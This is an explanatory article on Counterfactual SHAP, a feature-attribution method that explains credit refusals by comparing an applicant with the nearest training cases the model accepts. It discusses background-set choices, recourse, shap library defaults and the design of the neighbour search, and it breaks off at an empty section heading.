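# Counterfactual SHAP: Feature Attributions Computed Against Nearest-Neighbour Counterfactual Points

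## Shapley values, reference cases and counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual SHAP, or CF-SHAP, is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's decision about one case, such as a refused loan. Like related methods, it divides the model's output among the input features, such as income and missed payments. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* while working at J.P. Morgan AI Research, motivated mainly by lending. The method combines the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, with the counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby case with a different outcome. It differs from related methods mainly in which other cases it compares the applicant with.

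### A score, a threshold and a refusal

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model takes *m* features of each applicant, such as income, debt and length of credit history, and returns a number. Write *x* for the applicant's list of feature values and *f(x)* for the model score. A higher score is worse here, so it helps to think of it as a risk of default. The decision *F(x)* follows from a threshold *t*:

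$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (refused)} & \text{if } f(x) > t \\ 0 \text{ (accepted)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bank may refuse two applicants, one with a score close to the threshold and the other with a score far from it. The decision *F* is the same for both, but the score *f* differs.

In the United States, the bank must then tell the applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, according to the official interpretation of the credit rules that the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, publishes. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the rules are vague about what a principal reason is. A lender need not even give the direction in which a factor counted. It can cite "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short.

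The official interpretation suggests two ways of finding reasons. On a scorecard where more points are better, a lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. That text dates from 1985, so comparison groups were already an issue in credit scoring long before SHAP values existed. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

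### The Shapley value

Dividing a score among features resembles the older problem of dividing a group's earnings among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, plainly described the solution he had published in 1953. Players join the group one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. A player's Shapley value is the average change in what the group can earn when that player joins, taken over all the orders.

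One of his examples is a market in gloves, where a pair is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. Suppose Ann owns a left glove, and Bob and Carl each own a right glove. They can join in six orders. Ann completes a pair unless she joins first, so she adds a dollar in four of the six orders and her value is 2/3. Bob adds a dollar only if he joins second, right after Ann, which happens in one order. His value is therefore 1/6, and so is Carl's. The three values add up to the dollar.

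For the general formula, let *N* = {1, …, *m*} be the set of players, *S* a group of players that leaves out player *i*, |*S*| the number of players in it, and *v(S)* the amount that the group can earn. The Shapley value of player *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{m-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of player *i*, the amount *i* adds by joining the group *S*. The factors in front of it give the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Player *i* is equally likely to land in any of the *m* places, which gives 1/*m*. Given that |*S*| players come before *i*, each possible group of that size is equally likely, which gives the inverse of the binomial coefficient that counts those groups. In many papers, the same weight appears as |*S*|!(*m* − |*S*|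 − 1)!/*m*!.

The formula is appealing because it gives the only division with all of the following properties. The shares add up to the total. Players who always contribute the same amount get the same share, and a player who never contributes anything gets nothing. If we add two games together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games.

The value of this uniqueness outside game theory is open to dispute. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticize the requirement about adding games because it has no obvious meaning for an explanation. They also give the example of a model that multiplies independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the score, even if one value is extreme, so the result tells us very little.

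### How SHAP makes a feature go missing

Several researchers had applied Shapley values to models before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined the various methods in one framework and named it SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the model score among them.

The awkward part is *v(S)*, the score when only the features in *S* are "present". Most trained models cannot run with blanks in the input, so the usual computation borrows values from somebody else. Take a reference point *x′*, which is simply another case. Keep the applicant's values for the features in *S*, use the values of *x′* for all the rest, and run the model on the mixture. Then repeat this for every reference point in the background set *B* and take the average:

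$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x' \in B} f\big(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S}\big)$$

Here *x* with the subscript *S* stands for the applicant's values on the features in *S*, and *x′* with the subscript *N* \ *S* stands for the reference point's values on the remaining features. *B* is usually a sample of the training data, the same for every applicant.

In an invented example of the arithmetic, a model has two features, income and missed payments, and a threshold of 0.5. The applicant earns £28,000, has missed three payments and scores 0.9, so is refused. The reference point has an income of £40,000, no missed payments and a score of 0.3.

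| Taken from the applicant | Income | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £40,000 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Income | £28,000 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Missed payments | £40,000 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Both | £28,000 | 3 | 0.9 |

The applicant's income moves the score from 0.3 to 0.4 if it joins first, and from 0.7 to 0.9 if it joins second. Its attribution is the average of these two increases, 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.15. Missed payments add 0.4 when they join first and 0.5 when they join second, so their attribution is 0.45.

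A second reference person earns only £22,000, has missed no payments and scores 0.45. The model gives 0.95 to someone with the same income and three missed payments. Compared with this second person, the applicant's income counts in their favour, and the same arithmetic gives −0.05 for income and 0.5 for missed payments. With both reference people in the background set, the attributions are the averages, 0.05 and 0.475. Merrick and Taly (2019) showed in *The Explanation Game* that attributions against any set of reference points are averages of the attributions against each point. They concluded that a SHAP value explains a score only *in contrast to* some set of reference cases, and that many disagreements between Shapley-based methods come from different choices of that set.

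In the example the attributions sum to 0.525. The applicant's score minus the average score of the two reference points is 0.9 − 0.375, which is also 0.525. The property holds for any model and any background set, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy (other papers say efficiency or additivity):

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_i = f(x) - \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x' \in B} f(x')$$

Whatever order the features are changed in, the changes in score add up exactly to the difference between the reference point's score and the applicant's. Choosing the background set therefore fixes the total to be divided among the features. The average score over that set may be a strange thing for an applicant to be compared with, since, as Kumar and colleagues note, there may be no possible case with that score.

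Lundberg and Lee originally defined *v(S)* as the average score among cases that share the applicant's values on *S*. They then approximated it by treating the features as independent, which leads back to mixtures, with gaps filled by borrowed values. The two versions can disagree badly. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose model recommends men based on sex alone, in a population where every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the original definition gives "male" and "good lifter" 0.05 each, although the model doesn't use lifting ability. With mixtures, "male" gets 0.10 and "good lifter" gets zero.

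Some mixtures of feature values could not exist. If one feature is the product of two others, swapping it alone makes the three values inconsistent. The model was not trained on such cases, but its scores for them still affect the explanation. CF-SHAP uses mixtures despite this problem, which seems the better choice in lending. In discussing a rival approach, Albini and colleagues argue that a refused borrower wants to know why the model turned them down, rather than which features are associated with refusal in the data.

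Computing Shapley values exactly is slow in general, because the number of feature groups doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million with twenty features. A fast exact algorithm exists for models built from many decision trees, which are common in finance. This is partly why the 2022 paper covers only such models.

### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A refused loan applicant may care less about how much each feature contributed to their score than about what would have got them the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling applicants what would have changed the decision, without describing the inside of the model. In their example, the applicant learns that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have made an offer at £45,000. The idea draws on the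 philosophical notion of the "closest possible world", the smallest change to the facts that brings about the other outcome.

In the form that later work uses, a counterfactual explanation for *x* is a point *x′* that meets three conditions:

1. It receives the opposite decision, so *F(x′)* ≠ *F(x)*.
2. It is close to *x* under some measure of distance.
3. It is plausible as a case.

Of the requirements for a counterfactual *x′*, only the opposite decision is clearly defined. Measuring distance requires a common scale for pounds of income and years of employment, and there is no natural one. Plausibility is even less clearly defined. Some researchers take it to mean that *x′* resembles real data, others that it changes few features, respects cause and effect, or is something the person could achieve. Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often help people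 more than the single closest one.

Recourse is a change a person can make that reverses the decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, made the idea precise by listing each person's feasible actions and searching them for the easiest one that gets the person accepted. A person can acquire a doctorate, for example, but cannot lose one or change their age. A hypothetical applicant in the paper could cut the number of credit cards from five to three, or reduce a debt of $3,250 to $1,000. Some people have no feasible action that would get them accepted, and so have no recourse. A counterfactual point therefore may not provide recourse, since the nearest accepted case may be someone ten years older.

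### What each kind of explanation leaves out

A feature attribution ranks the features but doesn't show how to change them to get a better score. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a one-feature model whose score is 2 − (*x* − 1)², where, unlike in the loan example, a higher score is better. The feature and the score both average zero across the population. Someone with *x* = 1 scores 2 and gets an attribution of +2. Seeing a large positive attribution for an above-average value, this person might well try to increase *x*. But 2 is the maximum score, so any change to *x* would lower it.

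A better reference point removes only part of the difficulty. In the earlier example, the applicant earns £28,000 and the reference point earns £40,000. Income has an attribution of 0.15, but raising it to £40,000 lowers the score by 0.2, to 0.7, and the bank still rejects the application. Clearing the missed payments, which have an attribution of 0.45, lowers the score by 0.5, to 0.4, and the bank accepts. The attributions differ from these effects because each is an average over the orders in which features can join, and changing one feature alone is only one of the steps averaged. Kumar and colleagues raised this objection to desirable reference points in general, and it applies to CF-SHAP as much as to earlier methods.

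A single counterfactual shows a change that would alter the decision but does not rank the changed features by importance. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, observe that one changed feature may be indispensable, while another may have changed only to keep the point plausible and have no effect on the decision. The counterfactual does not show which is which. It also offers only one route, which may not suit the person. Providing many counterfactuals would give more choice, but a refused applicant would then face a table of other people's finances, with no agreed way to summarise it.

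The 2022 paper introduces CF-SHAP, which keeps the short ranked list of features and aims to make it useful for reversing a decision. According to the paper, ordinary SHAP compares applicants with people who may be nothing like them and doesn't show in which direction a feature would need to change. CF-SHAP computes each applicant's SHAP values using that applicant's own counterfactual points as the background set. In the main version, these points are the nearest training cases that the model accepts. CF-SHAP also adds a derived trend to each feature's value, which records whether the counterfactual points are on average higher or lower than the applicant on that feature.

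## What the standard background choices compare an applicant with

A student whose essay gets a B+ from a marking program could ask why it did not get an A−, or how it differs from essays in general. Merrick and Taly use this case to argue that the person who wants an explanation should choose the reference cases deliberately. For the student, essays marked A− are a better comparison than essays in general. They draw on psychology research which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. SHAP users often skip this choice and take whatever background set the software or a tutorial supplies.

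### One reference point at a time

Merrick and Taly's result that SHAP values are averages over single reference points has a short proof. For a single reference point *x′*, the score with only the features in *S* present is

$$v_{x'}(S) = f\big(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S}\big)$$

Against the whole set *B*, the value of *S* is the average of these scores. The marginal contribution of feature *i* is a difference between two such averages, which equals the average of the differences:

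$$v_B(S \cup \{i\}) - v_B(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x' \in B} \big[\, v_{x'}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{x'}(S) \,\big]$$

The Shapley formula multiplies each marginal contribution by a weight and adds up the results over all groups *S*. The weights depend only on the size of *S*, not on the reference point. So the sum over groups can come first, separately for each *x′*, and the averaging last:

$$\phi_i(B) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x' \in B} \phi_i(x')$$

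If some reference points count for more than others, the same steps give a weighted average.

It follows that any mixed background set gives a mixed explanation. Suppose that a share *p* of the set consists of people the bank accepted, and the rest of people it refused. Then

$$\phi_i(B) = p\,\phi_i(\text{accepted}) + (1-p)\,\phi_i(\text{refused})$$

Merrick and Taly set a threshold that accepts 15% of applications in one of their case studies, which uses data from the online lender Lending Club. If the background set is drawn from all applications to such a lender, 85% of the comparisons in a refused applicant's explanation are with other refused applicants.

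An average can also hide large differences between single comparisons. Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The hour of the day has the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the single comparisons, but its average attribution is only 3 rentals because the positive and negative values nearly cancel out. When they sorted the reference points into five groups with similar attributions, the average for the hour ranged from −247 in one group to +140 in another. They advise looking at the spread before trusting the average. The same advice applies to CF-SHAP, which also averages over its reference points, although attributions should vary less across 100 cases that resemble the applicant than across 100 cases from anywhere.

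A feature that the model doesn't use gets zero attribution with any background set. Swapping its value for a reference point's never changes the score, so its attribution is zero against each one, and the average is also zero.

### Fixed background sets and their questions

The usual background sets are the same for every applicant. For someone the bank has refused, they amount to the following comparisons.

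| Background set | What goes in | The applicant's question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | Every training case, accepted or refused | Why does my score differ from the average? |
| Random sample | Often 100 training cases | The same question, answered approximately |
| *k*-means centres | One typical case per cluster of training cases | Why does my score differ from those of some typical people? |
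| Fixed baseline | One chosen case, such as all zeros | Why does my score differ from that one? |
| Differently labelled cases | People who in fact repaid | Why does my score differ from those of people who repaid? |
| Differently predicted cases | Everyone the model accepts | Why is my score worse than those of the people it accepts? |

The whole training set suits a developer who wants to know what makes a case unusual, but it is less useful to an applicant. Albini and colleagues point out that an attribution means little to someone who does not know what the reference cases look like, and few borrowers know what the average person in a bank's data looks like. Also, at a lender that refuses most people, a refused applicant can easily have a better score than the average. The attributions then add up to a negative number, which favours the applicant overall even though they are meant to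 explain a refusal.

People use a random sample mainly to save computing time. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any kind of model, runs the model once for every combination of a feature group and a reference point. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, consider random sampling just as arbitrary as taking the first 100 training cases, which is common in tutorials. They warn that a sample can miss rare feature values. The attributions also change somewhat from one sample to the next. One remedy is to sort the training cases into five bins by predicted probability and draw 20 from each. This spreads the sample over good and bad scores, but it still compares a refused applicant with many other refused people.

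The *k*-means algorithm divides the data into *k* clusters of similar cases and represents each cluster by its centre. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation that rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value in the data. The rounded centre may not be a real case, because it can combine an income, an age and a debt that no single borrower has. Geada and colleagues recommend these centres for technically minded readers who want a comparison with a representative population.

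But a model's score for a typical case is generally not the average score of the cases it represents, so using *k*-means centres changes the comparison as well as the amount of computation. How much this matters seems to depend on the data. In a model of Californian house prices, Geada and colleagues got much the same attributions from the centres as from the full training set. On a large credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that the centres gave stable results from run to run, but the top three features often differed from those the full training set produced.

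A fixed baseline is easiest to understand in a model that adds up its inputs. Geada and colleagues take the input (1, 2, 3, 4), which scores 10. Against a baseline of all zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. When they replace the baseline with 100 random points whose values lie between 0 and 10, each feature averages about 5 in the background set, and the attributions become roughly −3.9, −3.2, −2.3 and −0.9. Both answers are correct, but the first is more natural only because zero means "absent" in this model. In a loan application, zero income is very bad and zero missed payments is very good, so an applicant with zeros everywhere is not a neutral baseline.

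Geada and colleagues also suggest comparing applicants with a "perfect candidate" who is certain to get the loan. To build a background set for this, the user picks a target score, and their software finds the training cases with the closest scores, then searches around them for more points with the target score. In the house-price model they set the target at the lowest price in the data, and almost every attribution was positive because nearly every feature of a house made it more expensive than the cheapest ones. They call these points counterfactuals, but unlike those in CF-SHAP, the points lie near the target score rather than near the applicant, and every applicant is compared with the same ones. This comparison is easy to explain to a customer. But a refused applicant only has to get past the threshold, and the features that separate them from the perfect candidate may not be the ones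 that matter for that.

Of the last two sets in the table, one is selected by label, which records the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, and the other by the model's decision. Comparing a case with borrowers who repaid can help a developer check whether the model distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones for sensible reasons. This comparison is odd for an applicant, because the model might refuse some of those borrowers too.

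Of the fixed background sets, the set of all accepted applicants comes closest to matching a refused applicant's question. Every accepted applicant scores at or below the threshold and the refused applicant scores above it, so the total to be divided among the features is always positive, and at least one feature must count towards the refusal. Merrick and Taly made this comparison for a high-income borrower in the Lending Club data. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all gained some weight, where they had almost none when the borrower was compared with all applications.

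Even so, most accepted people may have little in common with the applicant. Albini and colleagues give the example of a customer with new accounts and no mortgage. Comparing this customer with average customers, many of whom own homes and have older accounts, may bring up differences that the customer can do little about. The US credit rules suggest a comparison with people who only just passed, which narrows the set by score, but those people can still have completely different finances from the applicant.

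The summary table in the 2022 paper contains a mistake that could mislead anyone reimplementing these comparisons. It describes the reference points as cases with *F* = 1, or with the label 1, which is the refused class under the paper's convention. The text makes clear that they belong to the class opposite to the applicant's.

### How a feature can look protective when changing it would help

The first figure in the 2022 paper compares four background sets for one refused applicant and a model with two features. Against the whole training set, Feature A has a negative attribution because the applicant's value lowers the risk score compared with typical values, so it appears to protect against refusal. Against the nearest accepted cases, both features have positive attributions. Feature A's is larger because, near the applicant, the score changes faster along Feature A than along Feature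 B. An applicant who saw only the first explanation would leave alone the feature most worth changing. The other two panels use people with the opposite label and people with the opposite decision. Albini and colleagues consider these an improvement but still a poor guide to action, since many of the reference points have far better scores than the applicant or are very unlike the applicant.

The earlier loan example can reproduce the effect. The applicant's income of £28,000 has an attribution of 0.15 against the person who earns £40,000 and −0.05 against the one who earns £22,000. Now suppose that nine in ten reference points are like the lower earner and one in ten is like the higher earner. The attribution of income is

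$$0.9 \times (-0.05) + 0.1 \times 0.15 = -0.03$$

Income now appears to lower the score, yet raising it to £40,000 would lower the score further, from 0.9 to 0.7. The negative sign is correct as a comparison, because the applicant earns more than most of the reference people, but the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

Both reference people in this example score below the threshold of 0.5, so the model accepts them. Restricting the set to accepted people therefore does not remove the problem, and restricting it to *nearby* accepted people does not always remove it either. If the applicant's nearest accepted neighbours all earned £22,000, CF-SHAP would also give income a negative attribution. That would at least be informative, because people much like the applicant would have got the loan on a lower income, which suggests that the missed payments explain the rejection.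 The paper's figure uses an invented example, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs in real lending data.

### Nearby cases, whatever their decision

Another way to get a more relevant comparison is to keep the whole training set but give more weight to cases near the applicant. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, call this Neighbourhood SHAP. They replace the plain average in *v(S)* with a weighted one:

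$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_{x' \in B} d_S(x')\, f\big(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S}\big)}{\sum_{x' \in B} d_S(x')}, \qquad d_S(x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D\big(x_{N \setminus S},\, x'_{N \setminus S}\big)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

*D* is a distance, such as straight-line distance, measured only on the missing features. The bandwidth *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. With a very large bandwidth, all cases count equally and the result is ordinary SHAP. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the reference points become near copies of the applicant and all attributions shrink towards zero. Because the weights change with the group *S*, the result is no longer a fixed weighted average of the attributions against single reference points.

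Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, for example, explain a model's prediction of daily bicycle rentals for a hot day, with a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median day is at 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gives temperature a positive attribution, because warmer days generally bring more rentals. With a small bandwidth, the attribution turns negative. This agrees with the data, in which the correlation between temperature and rentals is +0.47 over all days but −0.08 among days about as hot as this one. Past a certain point, more heat seems to reduce rentals slightly, and a comparison with the average day cannot show that.

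Nearby reference points also produce more realistic mixtures, because swapping a few values between two similar people usually gives a third plausible person. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real cases from mixtures, and the classifiers did much worse when the reference points were nearby. CF-SHAP should share this advantage as long as the nearest accepted cases are close to the applicant.

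Neighbourhood SHAP is weak for explaining a refusal because it ignores the decision. Its attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the weighted average score of the neighbours, and the neighbours of someone well above the threshold have mostly been refused too. If an applicant scores 0.9 and the neighbours average 0.88, the attributions add up to only 0.02, although the applicant is 0.4 above the threshold of 0.5. They explain only why the applicant scores slightly worse than similar people. CF-SHAP compares the applicant with the nearest accepted applicants, however far away they are, so its attributions always explain the gap between refusal and acceptance. Those applicants may be some way off, which makes the comparison less local.

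Neighbourhood SHAP therefore seems better suited to a developer studying how a model behaves around one case. The developer has to choose a distance measure and a bandwidth. Small bandwidths give unsteady results where data are sparse, and distances become hard to interpret when there are many features. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which requires no new runs of the model because only the weights change.

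### Filling in missing features by correlation

All the methods so far fill a gap by copying a value from a reference point, whether or not it fits the values the applicant keeps. The usual name for this is *interventional* (or *marginal*) SHAP, because it resembles stepping in and setting a feature by hand. *Conditional* SHAP follows Lundberg and Lee's original definition, the average score among cases that share the applicant's known values:

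$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \,\big]$$

Here *X* is a random case from the population. For example, if the known feature is a high income, the missing features take values typical of people with high incomes.

In the removal-firm example, this is how lifting ability gets credit from a model that uses only sex. Nine in ten people in that population are men, so the average score is 0.9 when nothing is known about the applicant. Every good lifter is a man, so learning that someone lifts well raises the expected score to 1. Lifting ability contributes 0.1 if it is considered first and nothing if it is considered after sex, which averages to 0.05. The interventional version fills in sex at random even for a known good lifter, so the expected score stays at 0.9.

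Conditional SHAP therefore measures what a feature value indicates about the score, whether the model uses that feature or the feature is only correlated with others that it uses. This can be what a doctor wants, since a symptom may be informative even if the model never uses it, and Albini and colleagues accept that crediting correlated features may be desirable in medicine. But it can harm a borrower who wants to change the decision. A man who took lifting lessons because of his attribution would not change the model's score.

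The choice between the two versions is separate from the choice of reference cases. Conditional SHAP normally draws on the whole population, and the cases it uses depend on *S*, the set of known features. It averages over everyone when no features are known, and narrows to people who match the applicant on the known features as more are added. Those people need not have received the opposite decision. CF-SHAP uses reference points that are close to the applicant and received the opposite decision, then mixes their values with the applicant's without regard to correlations between features. A method could combine the two, for example by filling in unknown features according to the correlations among accepted neighbours. Albini and colleagues mention conditional backgrounds as a possible extension but do not test one.

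### What the shap library does by default

Most people compute SHAP values with the open-source Python library *shap*, whose defaults determine the comparison unless the user chooses one. Its main tool for models made of decision trees is TreeExplainer. According to the SHAP documentation, TreeExplainer's default setting since version 0.47, released in March 2025, is "auto". This setting uses the interventional method if the user supplies a background set. Otherwise, it follows the branches of the trees and uses the number of training cases that went down each path in place of a background set. Merrick and Taly class the original tree algorithm, which works this way, with the conditional methods. A user who supplies no background set therefore gets a comparison with the whole training population and a different way of filling gaps.

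To compute CF-SHAP with TreeExplainer, the user has to supply each applicant's counterfactual points as a separate background set. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, the default attributions add up to log-odds rather than a probability. TreeExplainer can explain probabilities instead, but only with the interventional method.

The size of the background set also has a default limit. According to the SHAP documentation, the component that handles ordinary tabular data keeps at most 100 reference points and draws a random subset if the user supplies more. A user who passes in 10,000 training cases, expecting the explanation to use them all, gets a comparison with 100. Because of this limit, Albini and colleagues gave CF-SHAP 100 neighbours in their main tests, so that both methods would use the same number of reference points. Someone who wants 500 neighbours has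 to raise the limit, or the library will use a random 100 of them rather than the nearest 100.

For years the library did this silently. In *improve transparency concerning background samples* (2024), the developer CloseChoice proposed a warning that would also show users how to raise the limit. Since version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, the library has logged a message when it cuts down a background set, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). But the message has the level "INFO", and Python's standard logging settings show only warnings and errors, so many users will probably never see it.

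## Finding the nearest accepted cases and a direction of change

CF-SHAP needs a separate search of the training data to find each applicant's reference points. Albini and colleagues then use the same points to work out whether the applicant's value for each feature should go up or down.

### The search, step by step

For a refused applicant *x*, the search has four steps:

1. Replace every feature value, in the training data and in the application, by its quantile. This is the share of training cases with that value or a lower one, so it lies between 0 and 1.
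2. Run the model on the training cases and keep those that get the opposite decision. For a refused applicant these are the cases with *F* = 0, despite the misprint in the paper's summary table.
3. For each remaining case, add up the differences in quantiles between that case and the applicant, ignoring plus and minus signs.
4. Take the *K* cases with the smallest totals as the background set.

If *Q*ᵢ turns a value of feature *i* into its quantile, the total in step 3 is

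$$d(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\, Q_i(x_i) - Q_i(x'_i) \,\big|$$

This sum is called the Manhattan distance because it resembles the length of a walk along a grid of streets. Each feature adds at most 1, so the distance cannot exceed the number of features. The quantiles serve only to find the neighbours. SHAP then runs on the original values, such as amounts in pounds and numbers of payments.

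The earlier applicant earns £28,000 and has missed three payments. In this invented example, the training data contain five people, and the quantiles come from a larger population.

| Person | Income (quantile) | Missed payments (quantile) | Decision | Distance from applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | £28,000 (0.35) | 3 (0.95) | Refused | |
| Dan | £29,000 (0.38) | 3 (0.95) | Refused | Left out |
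| Eve | £31,000 (0.45) | 1 (0.80) | Accepted | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Femi | £22,000 (0.20) | 0 (0.60) | Accepted | 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50 |
| Grace | £90,000 (0.97) | 2 (0.90) | Accepted | 0.62 + 0.05 = 0.67 |
| Hugo | £40,000 (0.70) | 0 (0.60) | Accepted | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 |

With *K* = 2, the background set is Eve and Femi. Dan is the most similar person in the data, but he is excluded because the model refused him too. Grace is slightly nearer than Hugo, although she earns £50,000 more, because only 27% of people have incomes between theirs. If the search used pounds and payments directly, income would dominate the distances, because a difference of three payments is tiny compared with a difference of thousands of pounds.

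Albini and colleagues set *K* to 100 in their main tests and searched at most 10,000 randomly drawn training cases. In a 2023 follow-up that used the same search, Albini and colleagues explain that this limit keeps the results from depending on the size of the dataset. In the 2022 tests, the limit affected only the Lending Club data, because the other two training sets were smaller. HELOC had 6,909 applications for home-equity credit, and the wine dataset had 3,428 wines.

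For Lending Club, the limit restricts the search to about 1% of the 961,326 training loans in the follow-up. The hundredth-nearest accepted case in such a sample would typically rank around 9,600th in the full data. A lender that searched all its records would find much closer neighbours, so the published tests may understate how local the method can be on a large dataset.

### What counts as near

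Quantiles are one way to compare differences in pounds with differences in payments. Wachter and colleagues instead divide each difference by a measure of the feature's typical spread. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021), an algorithm that builds counterfactuals from real cases, divides it by the gap between the feature's highest and lowest values. That makes the result depend heavily on extreme cases. One applicant with an income of £1 million would shrink the difference between £28,000 and £40,000 to about 0.01. With quantiles, that applicant would affect the difference no more than anyone else at the top of the ranking.

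But a quantile measures how common a value is, which may have little to do with how hard it is to reach. In the table, going from three missed payments to two covers a distance of 0.05, while going from one to none covers 0.20. These distances differ only because few people have missed several payments and many have missed none. Barocas and colleagues point out that such explanations assume the distribution of the training data is enough to put features on a common scale, which they list among several easily overlooked assumptions. The 2023 follow-up uses the same sum of quantile differences, called "total quantile shift", to measure how hard a change is to make, so the assumption affects the tests as well as the search.

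The search also gives every feature equal weight. A useful neighbour can fall outside the nearest 100 because it differs on a feature that the model ignores, even though that feature will later get an attribution of zero. Credit data often contain several measures of much the same thing, so if five features measure late payment, the search counts it five times. A lender could weight the features differently, but would then have to justify the weights.

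Features without a natural order are harder still. If a bank stores occupations as numbers, with 1 for accountants and 5 for waiters, the quantile distance between two occupations depends on the numbering. Brughmans and colleagues avoid this by setting the distance to 0 if two values match and 1 if they don't, and Geada and colleagues use the same rule in their counterfactual search. Under this rule, two different occupations are as far apart as the lowest and highest incomes in the data. The search will therefore tend to return people with the applicant's occupation, whether or not occupation affects the model's output.

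### Why use real people

CF-SHAP works with any set of counterfactual points, including artificial ones, which many programs can generate. Albini and colleagues chose real neighbours partly to make the tests easier to interpret. If they had used a generator, poor explanations could have been due to the generator rather than CF-SHAP.

Real cases are also plausible in the sense that each is a combination of values somebody actually had. Artificial counterfactuals can lead to implausible advice, and *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) gives the examples of advising an applicant to earn $1 million or to change gender. A real neighbour can still differ from the applicant in gender, so the change needed to match that person may be implausible too.

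A neighbour search also has practical advantages. Many generators improve a point gradually by following the slope of the model's score, which works poorly for decision trees because their scores change in jumps. A neighbour search only has to run the model, so it works with any type of model. It is also guaranteed to find enough points if the model accepts at least *K* of the cases searched, and a lender that must explain every refusal needs that guarantee.

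The idea is much older than SHAP. Dasarathy introduced the "nearest unlike neighbour" in 1991, according to *Naive CounterFactuals*, DEEL's documentation of a tool that returns the *k* nearest training cases with a different label.

Versions of the method define "unlike" differently. CF-SHAP requires only that the model's decision for the neighbour is different. Brughmans and colleagues also require the model's prediction for the neighbour to be correct, which in lending would mean that an accepted person went on to repay. They argue that the model's predictions are better justified around such cases, and that the neighbour is more likely to stay accepted if the bank trains a new model on the same data. That stability would help someone who plans to reapply in a year. But an accepted person who later defaulted is just as relevant to explaining today's refusal, because the model accepted them.

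### When the nearest accepted case is far away

The search returns 100 neighbours for every applicant, even those with no accepted people nearby. An applicant may have none nearby because of a very bad score or an unusual combination of features.

Keane and Smyth examined how often real datasets contain good counterfactuals. One of their examples is an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. An 80 kg man has had six units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. A good counterfactual is a man who differs only in having taken an hour and a half. A bad one is a woman who had a full meal and drank 6.5 units over three hours. She is under the limit, but she differs from the first man in four ways, so it's hard to learn much from the comparison.

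Keane and Smyth called a counterfactual good if it differed from the case in at most two features. They compared pairs of cases from different classes in 20 widely used datasets. In nearly all the datasets, under 1% of the pairs were good. In both credit datasets, 99.9% of the pairs differed in more than four features. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal produced somewhat more good pairs, but they usually remained very rare. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) gives this rarity as a reason for generating artificial cases.

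These numbers are less damaging to CF-SHAP than they may seem, because they cover all pairs, and an applicant's nearest neighbours should match more closely than a typical pair. CF-SHAP also doesn't need exact matches on most features, since small differences in many features still add up to a short distance. The numbers do suggest, though, that few applicants have even one very similar accepted case, let alone 100.

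The size of *K* makes this worse in small datasets. Slightly under half of the borrowers in the HELOC data repaid as agreed. If the model accepts a similar share, the training set has about 3,300 accepted cases, and 100 neighbours are about 3% of them. If *K* equalled the number of accepted cases, CF-SHAP would become the fixed comparison with all accepted applicants. A smaller *K* keeps the neighbours closer but bases the averages on fewer people. Albini and colleagues tested several values.

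An applicant cannot tell from the attributions whether the neighbours were near or far, because they add up correctly in both cases. A lender would be sensible to record the average distance for each explanation and treat unusually large distances as a warning. The lender could also restrict the search to people who share features the applicant cannot change, such as age, but that leaves fewer candidates, so the neighbours are further away on the other features.

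### Moving the neighbours closer

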